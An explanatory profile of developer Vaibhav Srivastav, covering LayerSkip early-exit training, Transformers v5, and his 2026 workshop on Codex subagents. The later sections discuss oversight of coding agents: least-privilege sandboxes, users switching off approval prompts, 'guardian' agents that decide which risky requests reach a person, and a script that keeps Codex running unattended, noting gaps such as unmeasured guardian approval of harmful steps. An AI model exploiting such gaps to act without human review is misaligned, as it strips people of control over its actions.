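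In most models, the intermediate layers predict words poorly because they aren't trained to do so directly. *LayerSkip* describes two changes that Meta's researchers made to the training. They skipped layers at random, the later ones more often, so that the model learned to rely less on those later layers. They also trained the intermediate layers to predict the next token through the same output step as the last layer. The resulting models were up to 2.16 times as fast at summarising news articles and up to 1.82 times as fast at writing code.

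Hugging Face warns in its documentation that the technique works only on models trained to exit early. A developer can turn it on for such a model with one setting, but would have to train any other model further or use a separate drafting model.

### Transformers v5

Srivastav's last major announcement at Hugging Face was for version 5 of the Transformers library, on 1 December 2025. Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, lists him as the last of its four authors. Version 4 was five years old by then. In that time, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), the library had gone from about 40 model designs to more than 400, and from 20,000 installations a day to more than 3 million. (Automated build systems reinstall software constantly, so the number of users is far smaller.)

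The new version addressed some of the problems that had prompted his talks on local AI. The team redesigned how the library loads weights around 8-bit and 4-bit formats, in which models were now commonly published. They also simplified its model definitions so that developers of other programs could use them as a single reference. InfoQ (2025) describes the aim as "ecosystem glue". Transformers now has a basic server, but its developers expect people with heavy traffic to use specialised programs such as vLLM.

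Srivastav's talks and biographies contain no developed argument for open weights and no position on AI regulation or large-scale risk. He wanted local AI to be more feasible, and the gpt-oss post mentions that many users need private or local deployments, but the post has 12 authors, so it is weak evidence of his own views. His recorded advice on safety is about coding agents and dates from his next job.

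### OpenAI and Codex

Srivastav joined OpenAI in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 was the company's leading model, according to his own account in the recorded workshop *Codex and Subagents* (Srivastav and Gil Guzman, 2026). He works in London on the developer experience team. At Hugging Face, he helped people use models from many companies, including OpenAI. He now does much the same work for one company's product, which runs mainly on models that users cannot download.

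Srivastav presented the workshop with his colleague Katia Gil Guzman at AI Engineer Europe in London. The conference ran from 8 to 10 April 2026 and held its workshops on the first day, according to AI Engineer (2026). Guzman described Codex as a model inside a harness, a program that lets the model run commands and tests but limits what it may do. Srivastav announced that Codex had passed three million weekly users the night before.

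People who hand several jobs to agents at once cannot read every line of code that comes back, so they need a first check they can rely on. Srivastav's answer was to have Codex review the code. Programmers usually review a diff, the list of lines that changed, but a change can break something elsewhere. If a function starts returning prices in cents instead of dollars, for example, the diff may look fine while an unchanged invoice page now shows amounts 100 times too high. Codex starts a separate process with its own review instructions, reads the diff against the rest of the codebase, and ranks the problems it finds by urgency.

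Srivastav said Codex reviews every proposed change at OpenAI by default, and called it one of the best reviewers in the industry, "in my own biased way". He gave no figures for how many faults it misses or how many of its warnings are false. When Codex has also written the code, it may overlook in review what it overlooked in writing. Having a different model review the code should reduce that risk. Srivastav and a colleague had just released a plugin for this, which lets people call Codex from Claude Code, Anthropic's rival agent.

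Most of his advice concerned subagents, which are extra agents that the main agent launches to work on separate parts of a job. OpenAI had made them generally available on 16 March, according to *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* (Willison, 2026). Codex comes with three types, and the developer Simon Willison could not tell how the "worker" differed from the "default". Srivastav explained that the worker carries out tasks such as building a feature, the default is a general fallback, and the third type, the explorer, reads and investigates.

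Users can also define their own subagents. A short text file sets each one's instructions, model and sandbox, the restricted environment that limits what it can change. Srivastav advised giving each subagent only the access its job requires. A reviewer or security checker should be able to read files but not alter them or run anything, while an agent that writes documentation needs permission to write. A reviewer that misunderstands its task can then produce a bad report but cannot damage the code. If it also has access to an outside service, such as the team's bug tracker, it may still be able to make changes there.

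His demonstration showed how easy the permissions are to get wrong. He asked Codex to start 20 subagents to check 45 agent definitions he had not yet published. His settings allowed only six subagents at a time, so they worked in batches. They reported that one agent, a performance investigator, had more access than it needed, and that others had sandbox settings that did not match their jobs.

The hardest question was when an agent should stop and ask a person. By default, Codex requests approval before risky steps such as deleting a folder or exposing a file to the internet. Srivastav admitted that he, like many users, had often switched these requests off, and said that this "is not safe". He said most of the requests do not need a person's attention, and recommended guardian approvals, an experimental feature in which a second agent reviews each risky request and decides whether a person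 needs to see it.

This is safer than no check, and may be safer than a tired person who clicks "approve" every time. But it leaves most decisions to another model, and he did not say how often the guardian approves something harmful. He tried to show the feature on stage but could not get it to appear.

He was also looking for ways to keep agents working longer without him. Four days before the conference, he had posted a short script on his GitHub account, Vaibhavs10, that prompts Codex to continue whenever it is about to stop, unless it has reported the job finished. A person using such a script may not check the work for hours, so the sandbox and the guardian have to catch any mistakes in the meantime.

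An audience member pointed out that Codex's cloud version did not use the skills stored in a project's code repository, and asked whether that would change soon. Skills are reusable packages of instructions that can include programs. Srivastav and Gil Guzman answered that the cloud sandbox cannot verify that a skill is trustworthy, so OpenAI does not allow skills there.
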